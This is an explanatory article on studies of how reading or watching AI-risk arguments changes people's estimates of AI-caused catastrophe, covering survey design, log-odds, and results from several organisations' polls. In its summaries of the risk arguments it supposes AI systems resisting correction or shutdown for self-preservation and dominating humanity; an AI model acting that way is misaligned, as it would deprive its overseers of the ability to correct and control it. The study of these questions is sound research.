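# Experiments on how exposure to AI risk arguments shifts individual estimates

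## What exposure studies measure and why they matter

Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. A person's risk estimate, informally called p(doom), is the probability they give to such an outcome. These estimates vary enormously, and people who work on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI from doing severe harm, give far higher ones than most AI researchers or forecasters. Exposure studies can help explain this gap by measuring how an argument for AI risk changes people's estimates. Participants read, watch or hear the argument, and researchers compare their estimates with the ones they gave beforehand, or with those of people who did not encounter it.

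The gap is widest in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which describes a spring 2023 project. Eleven "concerned" experts began with a median estimate of 25% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. Eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), began at 0.10%. The institute recruited the two groups because they disagreed, so the 250-fold difference probably overstates the distance between typical members of the two camps. AI researchers in general fall in between. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, though the question had no time limit.

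Participants typically read a short argument that AI systems may come to surpass people at most intellectual work, may pursue aims that people do not share, and may then be hard to correct. Their aims may differ from ours, the argument goes, because nobody has a dependable method of alignment, which Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defines as ensuring that AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. They may be hard to correct because a system that is switched off or altered will not achieve its aims, whatever they are. This supposed tendency of very different agents to seek the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, is called instrumental convergence. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop goals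 that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond.

### Exposure, selection and group polarization

People in AI safety may give high estimates of AI risk because they have heard arguments that most other people have not. Or they may have entered the field because they were already worried, or raised one another's estimates through discussion. These explanations can all be true at once, but they have very different implications for how much weight outsiders should give the field's estimates.

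Exposure means reading, watching or hearing an argument for AI risk without discussing it in a group. Similarly, someone who reads a leaflet about radon and then thinks the gas is more likely to have collected in her cellar has changed her mind through exposure.

Selection occurs when people with high risk estimates join or stay in a group and people with low estimates do not. A group's members can therefore have high estimates even if being in the group didn't raise them. A commenter on the forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* gives a similar example: most specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, but it would be a mistake to infer that most philosophers are. Atheists have less reason to spend a career on that subject, just as people who put the risk from AI at one in a thousand have less reason to spend a career on AI risk.

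Group polarization is the tendency of a group's members to hold more extreme views after discussion, in the direction they already leaned. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, traces the finding to experiments by J. A. F. Stoner in the 1960s. Graduate students of industrial management first judged twelve dilemmas alone, such as how sound a new company's finances would have to be before someone should leave a secure job for it. They then settled on unanimous answers in groups, and finally gave their private opinions again. In private, 39% had moved toward greater risk, 16% toward greater caution, and 45% had not moved. In later experiments, groups whose members initially leaned toward caution became more cautious. Group polarization also affects probability estimates. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* describes colleagues who rate, from zero to eight, how likely a product is to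 reach a sales target. If their median before the meeting is six, the group will usually settle on seven, and if it is three, on two.

Discussion does not always polarize people. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 Deliberative Polls, events designed to make citizens weigh the arguments on every side. They found no routine polarization and, if anything, slight moderation. This should reassure the AI safety community only to a limited extent because, as Luskin and colleagues stress, everyday conversation falls far short of the standard set by these events and mostly takes place among people who already agree.

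Exposure and selection are hard to separate in a real community. Sunstein (2019), in *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization*, points out that members who dislike a group's direction tend to leave, which makes the remaining members more uniform. The same difficulty arises in interpreting Field's finding that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of their skepticism, but researchers who think the whole subject misguided also have little reason to learn its vocabulary, which would produce the same correlation.

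This is why studies of people who read alone are useful. A participant with an article and a questionnaire has no group to talk to, so any change in her estimate shows the effect of exposure without discussion. Selection into the AI safety community cannot explain the change either, because she has not joined the community between her two answers. If an article or two moved ordinary readers most of the way to the estimates common in AI safety, there would be little difference left for polarization to explain. If readers barely moved, either exposure would have to work through much longer acquaintance with the arguments, or the other processes would have to explain more of the difference.

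The separation is imperfect. Sunstein gives two mechanisms for group polarization. The first is social comparison, in which people adjust their positions once they learn where others stand, partly to look good to others and to themselves. The second is a skewed pool of arguments. A group that leans one way mostly produces arguments for that side, and its members find them persuasive. Reading alone removes the group but not the skewed pool, since a one-sided essay also presents arguments for only one side. Some social comparison may remain too, because an article that reports what famous scientists believe about AI tells its reader where others stand. In experiments that Sunstein reviews, learning other people's positions without discussing them produced a shift about half as large as discussion did.

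The size of a shift also doesn't show whether the reader's new estimate is better than her old one. Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, argues that even polarization within a group need not mean its members are irrational. A person behaves sensibly if she changes her mind after meeting a good argument she had not heard before, or keeps her view after meeting a bad one.

### Before-and-after studies and randomized experiments

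The simpler design is the before-and-after study, in which researchers ask the same people the same question before and after exposure, with no unexposed group. It is inexpensive to run and shows how each person's answer changed. *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course*, an evaluation of a course for doctoral students, states the strong assumption behind this design, which is that each participant's second answer would have been the same as the first without the intervention. This is often false. The textbook chapter *Quasi-Experimental Research* cites a review of depression treatments in which patients on waiting lists improved by 10 to 15% on average before treatment. For such reasons, Campbell and Stanley (1966), in their handbook of research design, class the one-group before-and-after study as "pre-experimental" and reserve "true experimental"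 for designs such as the one that adds a control group.

Opinions about AI do not recover on their own as depression can, and outside news has little time to interfere when the two answers are only an hour or so apart. One remaining difficulty is that asking the question can itself change the answer. Many participants will never have estimated the probability of the end of the world before. The first question sets them thinking, and their second answer may differ for that reason alone. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, distinguishes moving from a moderate position to an extreme one from "articulating a position", which means moving from a neutral position to a moderate one. A newcomer who first answers 50% without much thought and then changes her estimate may only be finding out what she thinks.

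There is a remedy, though an expensive one. *Promoting coping competence for psychological stressors in nursing training* describes the Solomon four-group plan:

- a group that answers the question, receives the material and answers again;
- a group that receives the material and answers only afterwards;
- a group that answers twice without receiving the material;
- a group that answers once, at the end, without receiving the material.

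The difference between the final answers of the two groups without the material gives the effect of the earlier question by itself.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. Answers to hard questions vary a good deal by chance, so someone whose settled view is about 10% may write 2% on one day and 15% on another. Among people who wrote 2% the first time, many will write something higher the second time whether or not they have read anything, because their first answers were low partly by chance. This doesn't necessarily change the average of a whole audience, since accidental highs and lows roughly cancel. But it can badly mislead anyone who sorts participants by their first answers and then reports that those with the lowest estimates moved up the most.

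Answers can also change because participants guess what the researcher hopes to find, which is called a demand effect. The before-and-after design is prone to this because participants answer a question about doom, are given a persuasive case for doom, and then answer the same question again. Kestin and Soares, who surveyed the audience of a talk that Soares gave, acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates afterwards, and that anonymous polling could reduce but not eliminate this pressure.

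Missing answers are also a problem. Kestin and Soares collected 129 responses before the talk and 113 after it, but could match only 89 people across both. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base* explains that analyzing only the people who answered twice may not solve the problem, because they may differ from those who left. Comparing the two groups' first answers gives some idea of how serious the difference is.

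A randomized experiment randomly assigns people to groups that receive different materials. Both groups face the same questions, news and measurement errors, so any difference between them beyond chance comes from the materials. This design solves most of the problems above, but it does not fully remove demand effects, because someone who has just read an essay on human extinction can guess what the researcher is looking for more easily than someone who has read about something else. One remedy is a control argument, a text that researchers present as an argument for AI risk but that gives no reason to expect catastrophe. If readers of the control argument also raise their estimates, the content of the real argument did not cause that part of the increase.

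The choice of comparison text matters because the experiment measures the effect of the arguments only relative to that text. Field's baseline was a news article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which doesn't mention human-level AI or existential risk but is still about AI and danger. If that article made its readers slightly more worried, the experiment would have understated the effect of the arguments for existential risk.

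The results of even a well-run experiment may not apply to other people. Campbell and Stanley list two reasons that apply directly to AI risk. Answering a question before seeing the material may make participants more receptive to it, and the material may affect the kind of person who takes part differently from other people. The audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed had a mean estimate of 50.5% before the talk, so the responses of such people are a poor guide to how someone at 1% would respond. Neither design shows how much of a shift remains a month later unless the researchers ask participants again.

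### Percentage points and log-odds

Researchers can measure a change in a probability in percentage points or in log-odds. A rise from 5% to 10% and a rise from 50% to 55% are both 5 percentage points, but the first doubles the estimate and the second raises it by only a tenth. Log-odds reflect this difference. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). Going from 5% to 10% raises the odds from 1:19 to 1:9, a change of about 0.75 in log-odds. Going from 50% to 55% raises them from 1:1 to 11:9, a change of about 0.20.

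Percentage points are the natural unit for someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, because five extra points add the same expected loss at any starting probability. Log-odds are better for judging how strongly an argument moved a reader. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, evidence of a given strength changes everyone's log-odds by the same amount. The choice of unit can greatly affect comparisons between groups. By the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20% and the skeptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group moved 250 times as far in percentage points, but in log-odds the movements were about 0.29 and 0.18.

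Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so an analyst must decide what to do with participants who give those answers, and near zero they turn tiny differences into large ones. Both units are also less precise when participants choose from ranges instead of writing a number. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, and a move from one to the next could mean a change of 5 points near the ends of the scale or 20 in the middle. In either unit, an average effect, the mean change across everyone exposed, can hide how differently people responded. The average at their event rose by 6 points, although 61% of the audience chose the same range both times.

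Finally, the number depends on what people think they are estimating. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with an unfamiliar die. One face certainly bears a star, and three others may or may not. A person might reasonably answer 1/6 when asked how confident to be that a star will come up, but 4/6 when asked whether one could. In CSET's view, this kind of ignorance dominates the question of AI risk. Two studies with slightly different wordings can therefore report different estimates from people who believe the same things.

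## Before-and-after studies of news articles and videos

In December 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, the Existential Risk Observatory asked 500 American and Dutch adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within the next century. Each then read a news article or watched a video about the danger and answered again. The mean estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In a second study in April 2023, with 350 Americans and seven new items, the mean rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item.

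The Observatory has a stake in these results. It campaigns to raise public awareness of threats to human survival, and its targets included at least three articles in leading American media and three in leading Dutch media (Existential Risk Observatory, 2022). A finding that such articles did not change readers' views would have undermined its approach.

The first study, described in a paper by Alexia Georgiadis, consisted of ten surveys, each with 50 participants from Prolific, a platform that supplies participants for online research. Each survey used one article or video, and Otto (2023) lists all ten in *Paper Summary*. Three were videos: Elon Musk's warnings about AI, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and a CNN segment on Stephen Hawking's fears. The other seven were articles, four from CNBC, Salon, Vox and the Washington Post and three from the Dutch newspapers AD and Trouw.

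By April 2023 an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and several of the new items discussed that proposal. This time the Existential Risk Observatory also asked participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10. The rises in the table are approximate.

| Item (April 2023) | Mean rise in risk estimate (percentage points) | Mean rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
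|---|---|---|
| Time: Eliezer Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN: Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC: Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist: how to stop AI "going rogue" | 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video: the White House responds to concerns | 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article: an AI "godfather" on human extinction | 4 | 0.9 |
| Time: Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | 4 | 1.3 |

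Yudkowsky, whose article ranked first, is one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Barten is the Observatory's director, so the organisation was testing its own work alongside other people's, and it reported that its own did comparatively badly.

### How much of the rise came from the articles and videos

The December rise from 13.5% to 20.3% is about 0.49 in log-odds, or a roughly 1.6-fold increase in the odds. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project moved by only 0.18 on the same scale after far more argument. One possible reason is that most of the Observatory's participants had no settled estimate to defend.

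The 0.49 figure compares two means, so it may not describe the typical participant. Someone who goes from 1% to 2% moves by 0.70 in log-odds but barely affects the mean, while someone who goes from 10% to 60% raises it considerably. The April data show signs of this. The CNN item raised the mean by about 9 points, but its median was among those that moved least, and the Observatory suggests that a few very high answers may explain the difference.

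The starting figure is also doubtful. Before exposure, participants in December gave extinction by AI an average probability of 13.5%, but only about 7% of them named AI when asked for three events that could cause human extinction. The others may have thought several other causes were more likely, but it seems more plausible that many people had never considered the matter and wrote down a number because they were asked for a percentage. The Existential Risk Observatory concedes, in the discussion of its report on a later survey, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, that many participants "would just give a number (sometimes high)" even if they saw no existential risk from AI.

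Neither study had a control group, so they can't show how much of the rise the articles and videos caused. Outside events probably don't explain it, because participants gave both answers in one sitting. But the rise may include a demand effect and the effect of answering the same question twice, which the textbook chapter *One-Group Designs* calls "testing".

Comparing the April items partly makes up for the missing control group. Everyone answered the same question twice, so repetition should have had about the same effect in all seven surveys. If none of the items lowered people's estimates, that effect was probably no larger than the smallest rise, about 4 points. Yudkowsky's article would then have added about 7 points of its own.

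This reasoning has two weaknesses. First, with 50 people per survey, chance matters a lot. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two surveys would have a standard error of 3 points, and a 7-point gap between the best and worst of seven items would be weaker evidence than it looks. Second, the pressure to give the expected answer may vary with the item. An article calling for a shutdown of AI makes the expected answer more obvious than a report on a White House statement does.

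### Video, length and trust in the outlet

In December, videos had a larger effect than articles, by an average of 4.8 points (p < 0.01). But there were only three videos, all in English, while the articles included all three Dutch items, so the difference could also reflect language, speaker or outlet. The April results are mixed. The Fox News video raised the mean estimate twice as much as the Fox News article but raised concern slightly less, and a written article produced the largest rise of all.

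It is also unclear why the CNN segment, the most successful video, worked so well. Under Otto's post, one commenter credits Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another, Jakub Kraus, replies that the CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking but had no remarkable effect, and that most of the CNN video is an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, an excellent speaker. Each item had only one survey, so the data cannot show which explanation is right.

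Georgiadis also found that women moved 4.3 points more than men, and that people with a bachelor's degree moved 3.0 points more than people with other levels of education. The second result is less certain (p < 0.05), especially because the study also looked for differences by age, country and field of work, and making many comparisons makes it more likely that some will be significant by chance.

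To analyze length and trust, the Observatory pooled the fourteen English-language items from both rounds. Longer articles raised awareness in a larger share of readers, though the relationship was weaker for videos. There were conspicuous exceptions. The Washington Post article was about as long as the Salon one but had a much smaller effect, and the CNN segment on Hawking far outperformed CNN's later interview with Russell. Each trend rests on a handful of items that differ in much more than length, and the Observatory itself says more data are needed for a firm conclusion.

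The Observatory puts more emphasis on trust, inferring that reputable sources have more impact. Over 80% of participants placed some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News surveys, and the Fox News items raised awareness in the fewest people. But one of the two Time articles raised the mean estimate by 11 points and the other by 4, and the Fox News video did as well as The Economist. To learn whether trust matters, a researcher would have to show people the same text under different outlets' names.

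Opinions about policy also shifted. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports that the share of April participants who wanted AI companies to pause training systems more advanced than GPT-4 rose from 24% to 39%. The share who wanted the government to impose a pause if the companies did not act rose from 22% to 35%. Support afterwards was highest among people who had seen the CNN and CNBC items, both of which explicitly argue for a pause. Some of them may have been persuaded, but others may have repeated the recommendation they had just heard.

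### Counting only the rises

These studies measured "awareness" by asking participants, before and after exposure, to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next century, from most to least probable. The Observatory counted awareness as raised if a participant added AI to the list or moved it higher. It counted everyone else as showing no effect, including those who moved AI down or dropped it. By this measure, the December items raised awareness in 26% to 64% of participants, with an average of 40%. In April, the figure ranged from around 30% for the Fox News items to 52% for The Economist.

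The Observatory described the same rule for the percentage question, where the flaw is easier to see. Suppose an article has no effect, but 40 of 100 readers write a slightly different number the second time because they were unsure of the first. About 20 will go up and 20 will go down, leaving the mean unchanged, but by this rule the article would count as having raised awareness in 20% of readers. An article that made half its readers more worried and the other half less worried would score 50%.

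Vasco Grilo raised this objection under Otto's post, adding that the rule treats a tiny rise and an enormous one alike. He proposed using the mean change, and Otto answered that the full paper reports mean changes and that this should have been noted in its methodology section. Mean changes avoid the flaw because falls offset rises. The move from 13.5% to 20.3% and the April rises of 4 to 11 points are therefore better evidence than the range of 26% to 64%, which has the flaw.

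Random variation probably explains only a small part of that range, however. Only about 7% of the December participants had AI on their lists at first, so very few could drop it or move it down. If the items had no effect and the share naming AI stayed level, about as many people would add AI as drop it, so at most 7% of participants could add it, which leaves most of the 40% unexplained.

A bigger problem is that participants listed possible causes of extinction again just after spending several minutes on an article or video about AI. Some may have listed AI because it was fresh in their minds, even if they didn't think it was more dangerous than before.

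### Naming AI without a prompt

In the lists they wrote before exposure, about 6.9% of participants connected AI with extinction unprompted in December 2022, and 12.3% did in April 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but the growth is 78%, because the second figure is 178% of the first. It attributes the increase to the news coverage that followed ChatGPT. At least 80% of participants in every April survey had heard of ChatGPT.

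The share has kept rising. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives 15% for April 2024, 24% for December 2025 and 34% for the latest round, in 2026. Its coding rule counts "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". Each round surveyed a new sample, so the series cannot show how any individual changed or why. Prolific's users are also unrepresentative. Commenting on the first study, Peter Wildeford notes that they are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. This affects the trend less than the estimated level of awareness, provided the mix of users has stayed similar.

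### Asking people whether they changed their minds

A simpler method is to ask people once, after they have read something, whether it changed their view. Wilson did this in *Effective AI Outreach* with 100 Americans, who each read one of four short texts. One text, which took about three minutes to read, compares humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child cannot tell an honest candidate from a flatterer or a schemer, and AI developers may have the same trouble with a system more capable than they are. Of the people who read this text, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI.

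The figure was 68% for a story about gradually losing control to AI, 48% for a summary of expert opinion, and 40% for an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals. With only 25 readers per text, these differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Wilson assigned the texts at random, which allowed comparisons between them, but everyone read a case for AI risk, so there was no comparison group that read nothing.

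Asking people how much their opinion changed gives weaker evidence than asking for their opinion before and after. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, discuss a 2017 poll in which 29% of Alabama voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct made them more likely to support the Senate candidate Roy Moore. Most of them probably supported Moore anyway and used the question to say so. In experiments, Graham and Coppock found that people exaggerated their changes of opinion much less if they could first state the opinion itself.

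Wilson's participants had no such opportunity. Someone who had worried about AI for years could tick "much more concerned" to express that worry, even if the text told her nothing new. Asking for separate answers before and after exposure is still open to demand effects, but participants don't have to remember or reconstruct what they used to think.

Wilson's answer options were also unbalanced, with three degrees of greater concern but only one option for less. Twenty of his participants were friends and family, who may have known what he hoped to find. He believes that safe AI depends on a mass movement, and he ran the pilot to learn how to build one.

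## Single arguments, a control argument and the format of the answer

Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, and Nathan Young ran a series of polls in 2024. Unlike Wilson's pilot, the polls included a text that made no case for AI risk. Grace and Young had written up ten arguments that AI threatens humanity and wanted to know whether the ones they found weakest would also fail to persuade the public. They found the first poll's results so confusing that they ran three more. The four polls reached about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes the work as "small and scrappy", without careful analysis or error checking.

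According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, AI Impacts has received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to human survival. Grace told the magazine that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. Most of what she and Young found reflects poorly on the arguments for AI risk, so their interests are less worrying here than the Existential Risk Observatory's were.

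### The main poll

Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI, if developed, is to drive humanity extinct or leave it "substantially disempowered". The question had no time limit. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider, and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Each person then read one of eleven arguments, which were a few sentences long. They said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, and rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5. Finally, they answered the first question again.

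Most people (65%) gave the same answer both times, while 20% went up and 15% went down. With 500 participants, that is about 100 people against 75. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6 or 7 times in 100 (two-sided sign test, p = 0.06 to 0.07). Because AI Impacts rounded its percentages, the exact p-value could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.13. These counts also include the people who read the text that made no case for risk. The poll therefore gives only weak evidence that estimates rose more often than they fell.

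Among people who read a real argument, the mean estimate rose by "about 1.3%". This presumably means percentage points, since a relative rise of 1.3% on the overall average of 24% would be only 0.3 points. The figure also depends on how one converts the range on each answer button to a single number. AI Impacts used something like the geometric mean, which is about 11% for 5–25%, while the midpoint is 15%.

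Even at 1.3 points, the rise is much smaller than the 4 to 11 points in the Observatory's April study. It is about 0.07 in log-odds, compared with 0.49 for the Observatory's December study. The arguments were much shorter than a news article, and no famous scientist delivered them. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post, who claims some knowledge of the psychology of argumentation, noticed that the arguments also lacked concrete examples, which can make an argument seem incomplete.

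The small rise helps to interpret the Observatory's results, because Grace and Young's participants also answered the same question twice, with a text about AI in between. If this procedure alone added 4 points to estimates, their poll should have shown it. Repetition therefore probably explains little of the Observatory's rise, unless participants in the two studies reacted to it very differently. Demand effects are harder to dismiss, because they may be stronger after several minutes of material featuring Stephen Hawking than after a four-sentence text.

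### An argument about music

One of the eleven texts was a control argument. Like the others, it had a heading that described it as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

Participants rated the control argument the third most compelling of the eleven. It ranked third from last at raising estimates, ahead of two real arguments. Grace calls this a blow to the view that arguments persuade people better than random noise and that the public can tell the two apart.

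The rating is less of a problem than it seems. A commenter on the LessWrong copy points out that the text is a pretty good argument that AI will contribute to music, and that the question didn't specify what it should be compelling about. All eleven mean ratings fell between 2 and 3, so the text may have ranked third because of a tiny difference. Another commenter concluded that the ratings are effectively meaningless but that the changes in probability probably mean something.

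The changes are not a much better test of real arguments against the control. If the order of the eleven were random, the control would land in the bottom three 27% of the time. The test depends on how much of the 1.3-point rise would remain after subtracting the control's effect, but with 500 people spread over eleven texts, only about 45 would have read the control. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of that group's mean would be about 1.5 points, which is more than the entire rise. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.3 points would require roughly 930 people reading real arguments and another 930 reading the control text about music.

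Some individual answers were also hard to interpret. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5, lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%, and commented that most people expect the technology to turn out well. In a group of 45, one such change lowers the mean estimate by about 0.6 percentage points.

### Which arguments raised estimates

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a version of the ten real arguments. The table groups them by how much they raised estimates in the poll, from most to least.

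| Position | Argument | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Top group | Human non-alignment | AI may give some people the power to create a future that most others would find catastrophic |
| | Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them |
| | Loss of control via speed | Events will move too fast for people to steer them |
| Middle group | Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will dominate humans in the same way |
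| | Competent non-aligned agents | AI systems will pursue goals at odds with human welfare and will be capable enough to achieve them |
| | Loss of control via inferiority | People will hand most decisions to AI systems that decide better than they do |
| Lower group | Powerful black boxes | Developers do not understand how AI systems work, so powerful ones may do great unintended harm |
| | Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition, which can produce results that nobody wants |
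| | Large impacts | AI will change a great deal, and large changes usually bring large risks |
| | Control | AI may contribute substantially to music production |
| Last | Expert opinion | Typical experts think there is a substantial chance of catastrophe |

The top group of arguments concerns what AI Impacts calls normal human processes getting out of hand, while the middle group concerns dangerous new agents. This order is only weak evidence that the public finds human misuse of AI more worrying than AI with aims of its own, the danger at the centre of most writing on AI safety. In a typical group of 45 readers, about nine would have raised their estimate and seven lowered it. The difference between two arguments in the share of readers who raised their estimate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so most of the rankings could easily change if the poll were repeated.

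One result suggests that the order isn't pure noise. Grace and Young report that the four texts they considered worst (black boxes, large impacts, multi-agent dynamics and the control) did roughly worst. These four and expert opinion apparently made up the bottom five. If the order were random, four texts chosen in advance would all land in the bottom five only 1.5% of the time. However, Grace and Young already knew the results when they named the four, so hindsight may have influenced their list.

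### The expert-opinion argument and its 5%

Grace was surprised that expert opinion came last, because people constantly cite it in public to justify concern about AI. Commenters suggested that most participants learned from the argument, which was meant to alarm them, that experts were less worried than they were. According to one commenter, the poll's version said that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. The median participant's estimate was 11% and the mean was 24%.

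Psychologists call the pull of a recently seen number anchoring, and usually regard it as a bias. Here it might be sensible, because someone who wrote 20% without much thought has a good reason to lower it after learning that specialists say 5%. One commenter on AI Impacts' post combines the two ideas, suggesting that some bias first leads people to give a higher number than they really believe, and that they then move toward the experts' figure. He doubts that the median person really expects a one-in-nine chance of extinction, since the world would look quite different if they did.

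If anchoring explains the result, people who started below 5% should have raised their estimates and people who started above it should have lowered theirs. But regression to the mean would produce much the same pattern without any anchoring. A better test would vary the figure at random, with some people reading that experts say 5% and others reading 20%. A commenter on the LessWrong copy similarly proposes quoting individual scientists with more extreme views, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and quoting Yann LeCun, who is not worried, for comparison.

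The answer matters outside polls because newspapers use the 5% figure. In January 2024, they ran headlines saying that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines may have shocked people who had never thought about the subject, but they could have lowered the estimate of anyone who would otherwise have answered 11%.

### Adding counterarguments

The early results confused Grace and Young because far more people lowered their estimates than raised them, often while saying that the argument was fairly compelling. They now think the cause was the list of counterarguments under each argument. When the texts included counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them (sign test, p = 0.01). In the second and fourth polls, which left out the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

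Each counterargument was only a sentence or two long. Against the second-species argument, for example, AI Impacts objected that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. Against the argument about competent non-aligned agents, it objected that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations. One commenter thought the counterarguments were "consistently bad", as if AI Impacts had not talked to good critics. If that is right, even poor objections were enough to reverse the effect.

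Of the people who changed their answers, 25% raised them in the poll with counterarguments, compared with 57% in the main poll. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference (p = 0.002). But the two groups took different polls, so something other than the counterarguments may have contributed. Oddly, 70% of people changed their answers in the poll with counterarguments, but only 35% did in the main poll. Reading both sides may unsettle people, or the polls may have used different mixtures of sliders, buttons and text boxes.

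A commenter on AI Impacts' post found it embarrassing, as a human, that counterarguments so dramatically reversed the direction of the effect, and suggested following each one with a reply. In other words, people may be reacting to the mere existence of an objection. A kinder interpretation is that many participants already had a vague idea that AI might be dangerous, reflected in their first answers, and had never heard a reason to doubt it. The objections would then have been the only new information they read. On either interpretation, the effect of an article about AI risk may depend heavily on how much space it gives to skeptics.

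### Buttons, sliders and text boxes

Grace and Young also found that the answer format had a large effect. People who used a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to return a slider to exactly the same place without remembering the number. Some of the 35% who gave a different answer in the main poll may therefore not have changed their minds. This error should raise as many answers as it lowers, so it makes a real effect harder to detect but does not create a false one.

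Buttons should have the opposite effect, because someone who goes from 8% to 20% stays in the 5–25% range. Buttons might therefore record fewer changes of mind, but each change they record looks large. Grace was surprised that people who used buttons still changed their answers about as often as those who typed a number.

Buttons also led people to give substantially lower estimates before they had read any argument. Young's explanation, which Grace accepts, is that buttons marked "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers more noticeable and more socially acceptable. With an empty text box, someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely has to decide without help whether that means 10%, 1% or 0.001%.

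### Two percent or one in thirty million

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect of this kind. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the institute asked specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity's survival. For comparison, it put similar questions to 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%.

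Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview for Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the institute later asked the same group again. This time it gave them a list of events of known probability, such as the roughly 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than before, although nobody had given them an argument about AI.

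The fall from 2% to almost zero is about the same size in percentage points as the 1.3-point rise in AI Impacts' poll. In log-odds, the fall is about 13.3, nearly 200 times as large as the rise of 0.07. The comparison is rough because one figure comes from medians and the other from means, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

The estimate of 1 in 30 million can't be taken as what the public really believes. When the institute removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger says this could mean that they are badly calibrated or that they just want to say the risk is very low. As a similar example, he says that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI and would lean toward a low estimate of the risk of extinction, and then gave about 15%.

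The Forecasting Research Institute changed two things at once, the list of examples and the form of the answer, and commenters on its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which mattered more. One pointed out that people see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections, so "1 in X" may suggest tiny numbers even without the examples. Another suspected that the examples mattered more, and proposed an experiment to separate the two effects. One group would see rare events expressed as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and the other would see common events as odds, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

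Examples can also raise estimates. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, closer to the actual figure of about 1 in 50,000. Estimates of extinction risk from AI cannot be checked this way, because there is no record of such extinctions. The institute was using questions with known answers to find out which formats work best, but at the time of the interview it had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people.

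*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people may misread the "1 in X" format, thinking that 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500 because the denominator is larger. It recommends giving the same figure in several formats, which would also be sensible in questions about AI risk.

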